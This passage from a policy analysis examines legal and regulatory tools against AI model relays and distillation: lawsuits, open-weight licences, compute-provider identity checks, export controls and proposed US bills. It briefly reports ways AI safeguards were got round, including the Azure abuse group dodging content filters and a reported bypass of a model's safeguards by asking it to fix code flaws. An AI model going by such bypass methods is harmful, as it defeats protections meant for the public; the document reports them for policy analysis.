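Microsoft had a much stronger case than most providers would have against a relay because the keys were stolen. Henderson and Lemley consider claims about bypassed logins well tested, and nothing in *Van Buren* protects someone who uses a stolen key. Microsoft also argues that dodging its content filters was illegal circumvention, but this claim is more doubtful because the US Copyright Office has taken the position that getting around a model's guardrails doesn't count as circumvention. If a relay opened and paid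 for its own accounts, Microsoft would have to rely much more on the contract, or prove that the relay obtained the accounts by fraud.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Members then speculated about one another's identities, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame someone else. Others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft takes this as evidence of deterrence. Their reaction shows that the group was rattled, but not that its members gave up the trade.

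Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to US and foreign police. Neither its account nor Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports a final judgment or any payment. As one option, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million for 2,500 acts. Collecting that money from someone in Iran would be very difficult.

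Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys in September 2024, about three months before it sued, and it believes the group would otherwise have kept using them. The lawsuit gave Microsoft the defendants' names and control of the website, which cancelling the keys could not. That was probably worth the expense for a company of Microsoft's size in a case involving abusive images, but suing each of 10,000 relays would make little sense.

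### Licences on open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights have no accounts to suspend, so they put use restrictions in the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, is typical. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include a copy of the licence, keep Meta's copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama to train or improve another model that they distribute, that model's name must begin with "Llama". They must also follow an acceptable use policy that bans, among other things, weapons development, fraud and removing safety measures.

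Meta's license bars people and companies based in the European Union from using the versions of Llama 3.2 that handle images, but it exempts end users of products that contain them. A German company's staff can therefore use an American product built on one of these models, even though the company can't build on the model itself.

Henderson and Lemley think these licences are the weakest terms of all. An open-source licence normally allows copying that copyright would otherwise forbid, and anyone who ignores its conditions becomes an infringer. If the weights have no copyright, people need no permission to copy them, so threatening to withdraw permission has no force. Meta could still claim breach of contract against someone who accepted the licence, but would find this harder against someone who got an altered copy from somebody else.

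The terms can also be lost when a model is built into other software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the restrictive clauses disappeared because the application had a more permissive licence. That isn't always a breach, since a programmer may license their own code separately from the model it loads. But the next person to copy the project is unlikely to look for the model's original terms. Henderson and Lemley also found that Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran a page offering its model with no link to any terms.

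Stable Diffusion is also a good test of whether developers enforce these licences. Its licence forbids using it to harass people, yet users have made large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley know of no lawsuit by a model's creator against such users. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but under public law, not the licence.

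Legislators can also require developers to include a downstream clause. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI companies to put hidden labels in generated content and to make licensees keep that feature. A company that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the law itself, so it doesn't depend on copyright or a valid contract. Violations are still hard to discover if the model runs on a private machine.

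### What EU law requires between companies

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that want to build on their models. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do, and include the licence and the acceptable use policy. A European company that builds on Claude therefore can't easily claim that nobody told it Anthropic's rules. However, breaking Anthropic's policy isn't in itself an offence under the Act.

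Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Llama's restrictions probably disqualify it from the exemption. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less computing power.

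The guidelines also address a case closer to circumvention, in which a business builds a model into a product sold in the EU even though the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market. The Commission treats that business as the model's provider, so it takes on the documentation duties and perhaps the heavier ones for systemic risk. This could discourage businesses from ignoring a regional restriction, but only in the EU, which Anthropic and OpenAI both serve. The Act doesn't cover a relay that sells Claude to programmers in Shanghai from a server in Singapore.

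Anthropic has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its most capable models. If resold access made one of those models much more dangerous, the Commission could ask what Anthropic had done about it. The relay would then face pressure only through Anthropic's own controls.

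## Duties on companies that rent out computing power

A relay operator can ignore Anthropic's terms, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may never have agreed to any terms. Both still need a computer, and many rent one from a compute provider, a company that rents out hardware for training or running models. The biggest providers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but many smaller firms rent out ordinary servers, which are enough to run a relay.

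Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, report some of them and cut others off. How well this would work depends on what the companies can see.

### What a compute provider can see

If a company rents 1,000 AI chips for three months, the compute provider knows who signed the contract, how the customer pays, which chips it uses, how those chips are connected and how long they run. The provider can also measure how much data enters and leaves the machines, and see which internet addresses the machines connect to. It can easily estimate the amount of computing by multiplying the number of chip-hours by the speed of the chip.

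Providers can find it hard to tell what a customer's computing is for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that training a model and running a finished one (inference) can both keep many chips busy. They suggest looking at how the chips are networked, since training works best on one large cluster with very fast connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) expresses more confidence that providers can tell large-scale training from inference, using non-confidential information that they mostly already have.

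Compute providers normally don't see their customers' prompts, answers or training data. They promise privacy in their contracts, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. If a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server to write exploits, the provider sees that the server is busy, much as it would if a hospital were using the model to summarise patient notes.

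A company that runs an open-weight model itself and sells the answers does see the prompts, as Anthropic does on its own API.

The company hosting a relay can't read the encrypted requests, but it can see connections going out to Anthropic and connections arriving from China, which Anthropic can't see.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim want the US government to require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks, like those banks use, on their largest AI customers. The checks would start with customers who use as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the best models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would cover only a handful of companies. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

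The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. At the threshold, it would cut off any customer who hadn't passed the checks. A customer would have to supply:

- Proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors.
- The names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers of key staff and of the real owners.
- A general description of what the computing is for, with details of anyone renting it from the customer.

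The provider would keep records of all these customers but report only those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include a listing on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing than today's best models need.

Egan and Heim prefer this to a complete ban on renting to China. They argue that a cloud company can stop a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. But a lab that has finished training can download the model's weights and keep them after the cloud company cuts off its access.

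Egan and Heim also expect evasion. A lab could split its work among several cloud companies, much as bank customers split their deposits to avoid the reports US banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Congress later made that a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare customers through private set intersection, a technique that reveals the names two lists have in common without exposing the rest. A very large training run is also awkward to split, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

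Banking also shows that the rules need penalties. Egan and Heim report that US regulators didn't enforce the bank reporting law for its first decade or so, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

### The cloud rule that the US proposed in 2024

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring companies that rent out servers to verify their customers' identities. In October 2023, President Biden added a duty to report some AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, combined the two in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

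The identity checks would have applied no matter how much computing power a customer rented. US companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email, phone number, payment source and IP addresses, even for a free trial of one small server. They would also have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign owners, though each company could have designed its own procedure. US resellers would have had the same duties, and US providers would have had to require similar checks from foreign resellers. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict accounts used for malicious hacking, including all accounts from a country where the problem was widespread.

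The rule's reporting duty covered large models that could help with hacking. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, providers would have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that "results or could result" in training such a model. Because of the word "could", the duty might have applied to almost any large rental. Commerce planned to define the technical conditions separately and update them. Biden's order had used an interim threshold of 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications).

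The public could comment on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* predicted that BIS would then issue a final rule, but BIS apparently never has. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal when the entry was checked in March 2025. By then, Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own order from 2021.

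The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three planned actions for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, but not the cloud rule. The rule is also absent from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which lists pending, completed and withdrawn rules. That list covers only rules affecting international trade, so the rule's absence is weak evidence that Commerce has dropped it. The rule seems dormant, with no sign that Commerce has finished or formally withdrawn it.

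### The Remote Access Security Act

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but BIS doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may therefore be able to rent it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the US think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If so, renting increases China's advanced AI computing power by about 60%.

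The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, to close this gap. Its bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access and punish people who don't get them, but it wouldn't ban any rental by itself. The Senate's version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
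| Who needs permission | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Technology covered | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced chips |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Rented cloud infrastructure, used from outside the US |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
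| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow because it covers a company that rents raw servers to train a model but not one that uses a managed training platform. IAPS says the House version's wording appears to cover online software as well as hardware, so Commerce could also control access to finished models such as Claude. Neither version sets a training threshold or requires know-your-customer checks, though Commerce might add such conditions later.

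The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still not law in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. The next day, two House members introduced a milder Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), an IANS story.

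### What the May 2026 guidance covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. The same applies to Macau and to other countries in a group that includes China.

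This requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved part of it into a new rule on AI chip exports, and in May 2025 BIS said it wouldn't enforce that rule's new requirements. Companies then asked whether the older requirement still applied. Under the guidance, it does, but genuine data centre operators can keep using chips they already have until further notice.

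*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that US companies may have sold an unknown number of chips through this gap for over a year. The guidance treats the requirement as having been in force all along, so it doesn't admit that. But FDD is right that the guidance gives sellers no new duty to find out who ends up with their chips.

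The guidance doesn't mention rented access. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to receive the chips, but the guidance doesn't stop it from renting access to them at a Malaysian data centre.

A different rule covers some rentals. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has considered exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must describe the recipient's KYC procedures and list any intended cloud customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. If the recipient rents out the chips, it must deny access to military users and other banned parties. It also needs BIS approval to give undisclosed customers model weights trained on the chips.

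These conditions cover inference as well as training, with no minimum amount of computing. But they apply only to chips exported under these licences, so they don't affect a Chinese company renting from a data centre in another country.

### What a training threshold misses

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. These are called active parameters, and each one takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If a model with 32 billion active parameters generates a billion tokens, which is as much text as several thousand novels, the total is about

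2 × 32 billion × 1 billion = 6.4 × 10^19 operations

That is about 1.6 million times less than a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip doing 100 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about a week, but would take more than 31,000 years to reach the threshold. The model might need several chips to fit in memory.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The table uses the same model for each job.

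| Job | Operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a billion tokens | 6.4 × 10^19 | 1.6 million times |
| Train further on a billion tokens, for example to remove refusals | 1.9 × 10^20 | 520,000 times |
| Train on 310 billion tokens of distilled data, the top estimate for MiniMax | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1,700 times |
| Train from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^24 | 35 times |

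These figures are approximate and leave out the extra computation that long documents require. An agent may also read far more than it writes, but even with 50 tokens read for each one generated, the first job would still be only about 1/30,000 of the threshold.

A relay would fall far below the threshold because its customers' requests run on the model provider's machines. So would someone using a contractor's borrowed login, for the same reason. A distiller also uses the provider's machines to collect answers, and its later training on rented chips would usually be too small to reach the threshold. Someone who combines a closed model with an open-weight one can do both parts of the job without approaching it.

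A 10^26 threshold can catch a lab that rents a huge cluster to train a new frontier model. This would sometimes warn the government about a powerful open-weight model before the lab publishes the weights. But the last row of the table shows that a lab could train a useful model from scratch and stay well below the threshold. The rule also wouldn't cover a lab that owns its chips or rents them in a country without the rule.

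Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch someone generating a billion tokens would cover almost anyone who rents an AI chip for a week. Counting all computing instead of just training wouldn't help much either. A company that served five trillion tokens a day with this model would reach 10^26 operations in about ten months, but that would identify a popular hosting company, not the criminals among its customers.

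### Notices about relays

The host of a relay could instead have a duty to respond to reports about the relay, which wouldn't require the host to read anyone's prompts. Suppose Anthropic finds that one server has used dozens of accounts opened with stolen cards. It sends the hosting company the server's address, the times of use and the evidence. The host asks its customer for an explanation and suspends the server if it doesn't get a credible one within a few days.

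Identity checks would make these notices more useful. If a host knows that one customer rents 50 servers, a notice about one of them can lead it to the other 49. If the law let the host share the servers' addresses, Anthropic could then review the accounts that use them. The 2024 proposal would have helped, because it covered virtual private servers and proxy services as well as AI chips. But it didn't require checks on customers with only US owners, so an operator could have avoided the checks by renting through such a customer.

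Hosts shouldn't have to act on every complaint that a customer has broken Anthropic's terms. The host never agreed to those terms, and breaking them isn't necessarily illegal. A legal duty to act would be easier to justify when the complaint involves stolen keys, accounts opened by fraud or access that export law forbids. Even then, an AI company might report a lawful gateway or aggregator, by mistake or to hurt a competitor. The customer would need a chance to reply before being suspended, and false reports should carry a penalty.

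The bigger weakness of a notice system is that relays are spread across so many hosts. The networks in Team Cymru's first count hosted only about 24 relays each on average, so the system would need cooperation from hundreds of companies, many outside the US. A relay operator can also replace a small server quickly, and doing so costs much less than replacing a $200 subscription. Information from hosts would therefore probably help Anthropic more than shutdowns would, because it could lead to the accounts.

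### Checks by companies that serve open-weight models

A company that sells answers from an open-weight model can do much more to prevent misuse than one that rents out bare servers. It could filter requests for working exploits, verify customers who need the filter off for security testing, and keep records for a limited time. Anthropic uses the same controls on Fable and Mythos. The duty should depend on what the model can do rather than how much computing the customer uses, since producing one exploit takes very little computing.

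Neither the 2024 proposal nor the Senate bill is well suited to this, because both focus on customers who rent infrastructure to run their own software. IAPS's suggested amendment to the Senate bill would come closer by covering managed services that let a customer operate an AI model. But the bill is about customers tied to four countries, and criminals may have no ties to any of them.

The customer could respond by renting a bare server and installing the model there. GLM-5.3 fits on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips, and many ordinary businesses rent machines like that. Checks on paid services would therefore work best against people who lack the skill or patience to run a large model themselves, and would do little against an organised gang.

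Duties to record prompts would affect privacy more than chip-hour monitoring does. Some businesses choose open-weight models because they don't want a large AI company to keep their data, and a duty to store every prompt would take away much of that benefit. Keeping only the requests that a filter flags would be less intrusive, but the computing provider would have trouble spotting a job divided into harmless-looking parts.

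### Cost and displacement

Industry groups opposed the 2024 proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC expensive, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, objected that the rule had no coherent scope and didn't explain what an adequate identity programme would involve. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for the checks. Their concern about small hosts is still reasonable, because a small host may rent out cheap servers with almost no staff, while a large cloud company already has compliance lawyers.

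The cost depends heavily on which customers companies have to check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Their proposal would cost far less because it covers only a handful of very large customers. Verifying every foreign customer who rents a small server would cost much more than their proposal but, unlike it, could reach relays.

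In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF doubts that identity checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that used valid accounts, and worries that the paperwork would take staff away from finding attacks. A relay that rents its server through a real person would also have a valid account. This is a good reason to combine identity checks with notices, which begin with evidence of what a server has done.

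Customers could also rent computing power abroad. Akin Gump reports warnings that even honest AI developers would leave US cloud companies to avoid the checks. The 2024 proposal exempted foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so a customer might have avoided the checks just by switching to the same company's subsidiary in another country.

For large AI data centres, Egan and Heim propose persuading other countries to adopt similar rules and, if necessary, threatening to withhold US chips. That threat could work on a company that needs thousands of the latest chips, but not on a relay's host, which can run the relay on an old server with no AI chips.

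## Export controls, sanctions and bills aimed at intermediaries

A relay needs no advanced chips, so export controls on hardware barely affect it. The US government could instead require a licence for access to the model, or punish people who resell that access. It tried licensing for 18 days in June 2026. A bill in Congress would punish resellers, and some lawyers argue that the president can already do so.

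### What US law means by an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. If a US company ships controlled chips to Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends them on to China, that is a re-export, and US rules still apply. Handing them to another company inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which can also require a licence.

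Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export is any release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Permanent US residents don't count as foreign. If an engineer in California gives controlled design documents to a Chinese colleague who isn't a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to China.

BIS can also restrict particular recipients by putting them on its Entity List. Sellers then need a licence to supply them with items under US export jurisdiction, and BIS often refuses to grant one. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Getting off the list can be slow. The Wire China (2025) describes a Singaporean company whose lawyer was still asking for it to be removed after a change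 of president.

BIS can act faster and more privately by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

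### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. A Canadian living in Chicago may have a US address, phone number and bank card, so the company's ordinary checks wouldn't distinguish her from an American.

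The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. By its account, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, the company later said that Amazon researchers had reported the bypass and that in one case Fable had also written code.

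A nationality rule was a strange way to fix a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks, which leaves the government with blunt emergency tools. Anthropic made a similar complaint, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

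On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had the stronger safeguards. The government apparently trusted a short list of known customers more than Fable's filters.

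Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said the models no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on security protocols and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, so the Commerce Department hasn't conceded that it lacked the power to impose it.

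The order cut off the relays' supply of both models. But Uren (2026) points out in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that it could do so only because it effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Chinese programmers could still buy Anthropic's other models through relays, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 while the order was in force.

### Whether answering a request is an export

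Suppose a relay in Singapore passes Claude's answers to a customer in Shanghai. If access to Claude is a controlled export, the relay's operator may be re-exporting it without a licence, which may be a crime under US law. If it isn't, export law doesn't cover the resale, though the operator has still broken Anthropic's terms and may have committed fraud to get the accounts.

The June letter was lawful only if the models were items that BIS may control and giving someone access to them counted as exporting or releasing them. Both claims were new. Mayer Brown, a law firm, writes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

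The claim about access is harder to defend, because when someone sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the server and the user receives only the answer. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

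The government could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because a customer who asks enough questions can copy some of what the model does, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't turn a chat with Claude into a release.

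The comparison isn't perfect, because a lab with 25,000 accounts can learn far more from Claude than any single customer can. That is a reason to control large-scale extraction, but not to require a licence when one Canadian asks a question about a contract.

The Harvard essay credits another theory to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. If Claude told a foreign user how to build a controlled item, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This theory seems the most promising basis for a narrower rule, but it doesn't justify the June order, which covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

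The government had a better case on the facts than on the law. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. By contrast, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written three days after the order, called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

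Even so, the military intelligence rule cited in the letter applies to users from particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds so widely.

The courts haven't settled whether the order was lawful. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of the reason for a judge to rule.

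Congress could settle whether BIS can control remote access to future models. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license such access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. BIS could also publish technical criteria for the models it is concerned about, so that developers know in advance which ones might need a licence. That would be fairer than a letter sent without warning, but without a change in the law it wouldn't establish that a model answering a user's question counts as an export.

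### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, 2026. The bill defines reselling access as misconduct in its own right, which avoids the export question.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls a relay operator a "fraudulent account network provider". The term covers any foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts through which "entities of concern" can use closed models despite the developer's location rules. Anyone located in China or Russia is an entity of concern, so a relay that sells only to students in Shanghai fits the definition. The definition does not cover a service that only disguises people's locations so that they can speak and read freely online.

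The bill also defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised distillation of a US company's closed model by someone who has evaded access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials may infer the purpose of requests from their pattern, for example when many coordinated accounts concentrate on one skill.

The State Department would have 180 days to work out who is distilling US models and who is supplying the accounts. Three consequences could follow:

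- The State Department would publish a list of those who had conducted or directed extraction attacks in the past year.
- A committee of government agencies would vote on adding offenders, and companies they own at least half of, to the Entity List.
- The president could freeze offenders' US property and forbid Americans to deal with them.

These consequences apply to different people. The table applies the introduced text to five cases.

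| Who | Public list | Entity List vote | Possible asset freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab that distils Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relay in China that supplies such a lab | Only if it helped direct the campaign | Yes | Yes |
| Relay in China with only ordinary customers | No | No | Yes |
| Relay in Singapore, with no Chinese ties, that supplies such a lab | Only if it helped direct the campaign | Yes | Apparently not, unless it took part |
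| Relay that a US company runs | No | No | No |

The bill is therefore mainly about distillation. The typical relay could face an asset freeze but wouldn't appear on the public list. The last row matters because some resellers reportedly use US shell companies, though the government could still pursue a foreign owner. The required Entity List vote covers only conduct after the first assessment, so it wouldn't apply to the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. BIS can still list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers.

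FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, argues that China uses distillation to get around the controls on chips. Critics object that the bill's definition of an attack depends too much on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often (何映辰, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They want the definition to cover only cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want the law to protect safety research and open-source development.

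This criticism is persuasive. Under the introduced text, a company in any foreign country becomes an entity of concern if it conducts an extraction attack. A French startup that opened an account under its own name, paid in full, and trained a small model on Claude's answers could be put on the same public list of attackers as companies that used thousands of false identities. Anthropic could also widen or narrow the reach of a federal sanctions law by editing its own terms of service.

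The critics also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. The bill forbids the State Department to publish confidential information from AI companies without their permission, so an accused company might never see the records that put it on the list. The agencies' September advisory shows why that matters, since it listed models that came out after DeepSeek had supposedly copied them.

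The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0 on April 22, so some of these details may have changed. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the amended bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expects that very few additional people and companies would face penalties, although the trade has thousands of sellers.

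The Lobby's legislation tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists the bill's passage by the House as pending. On November 15, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors have about a month left before they would have to reintroduce it.

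### A bill for voluntary guidance

In October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a gentler bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps AI research.

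Harrigan worries that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind US companies for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the US market falters. He offered those figures as his opinion, without a source. Standards would do little to reduce this cost advantage, because AI companies could ignore them and distillers would face no penalty.

The definition may be the most useful part, because if NIST described in technical terms how an attack differs from legitimate training, Congress could use that description in a sanctions law instead of relying on each company's contract. This bill also lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

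### Using the powers the government already has

In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Lawfare, November 2026), Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers. These resellers are easy enough to find because they advertise openly on Taobao, Telegram and GitHub.

Feldman calls the resale illegal, but Fable 5 has needed no export licence since Lutnick withdrew the June order. Any illegality under US law would therefore have to come mainly from how a relay gets its accounts, for instance with stolen cards or false identities. A relay that buys ordinary subscriptions through willing account holders is less clearly illegal.

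Joe Khawam proposes a sequence of export controls and sanctions in *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026). The US would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. The president would then declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions law. The Treasury could then freeze the assets of relay operators and of individual executives and engineers. If the labs continued distilling, the Treasury would apply the same sanctions to them.

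He prefers gradual escalation because the aim is to change the labs' behaviour, and a company that has already lost everything has no reason to stop. For the same reason, he wants the government to state what a lab must do to get each penalty lifted.

The Entity List is a poor tool against relays. It stops a company from buying controlled US goods, but a relay can run on a cheap server with public software. If access to Claude isn't an export, listing the relay wouldn't create a new legal barrier between it and Anthropic. Listing matters more to a lab that needs advanced chips, but it doesn't always stop the lab from releasing new models. BIS listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

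Blocking sanctions would do more, because US companies would have to stop serving the operator. It could lose its cloud servers, card payments and pages on Microsoft-owned GitHub. Companies that issue dollar stablecoins can also freeze tokens in a wallet that the Treasury names. But sanctions may have little effect on an operator in China who takes yuan through WeChat, rents a server in Asia and owns nothing in the United States.

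An operator who did sue might argue that a model's answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA doesn't allow the president to restrict. Legion made a similar argument against the June order. Sanctions based on account fraud would be easier to defend than sanctions on the trade in answers.

### Covering the whole market

A sanctioned company can avoid restrictions by setting up a new company under another name. Khawam cites research by the risk intelligence firm Kharon, which found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote its Affiliates Rule to stop this by extending each listing to companies at least half owned by the listed firm. It then suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

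Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws lessons for AI controls from the market in spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. When one country tightened its export rules, sellers opened subsidiaries in another. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. The paper therefore recommends regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors together.

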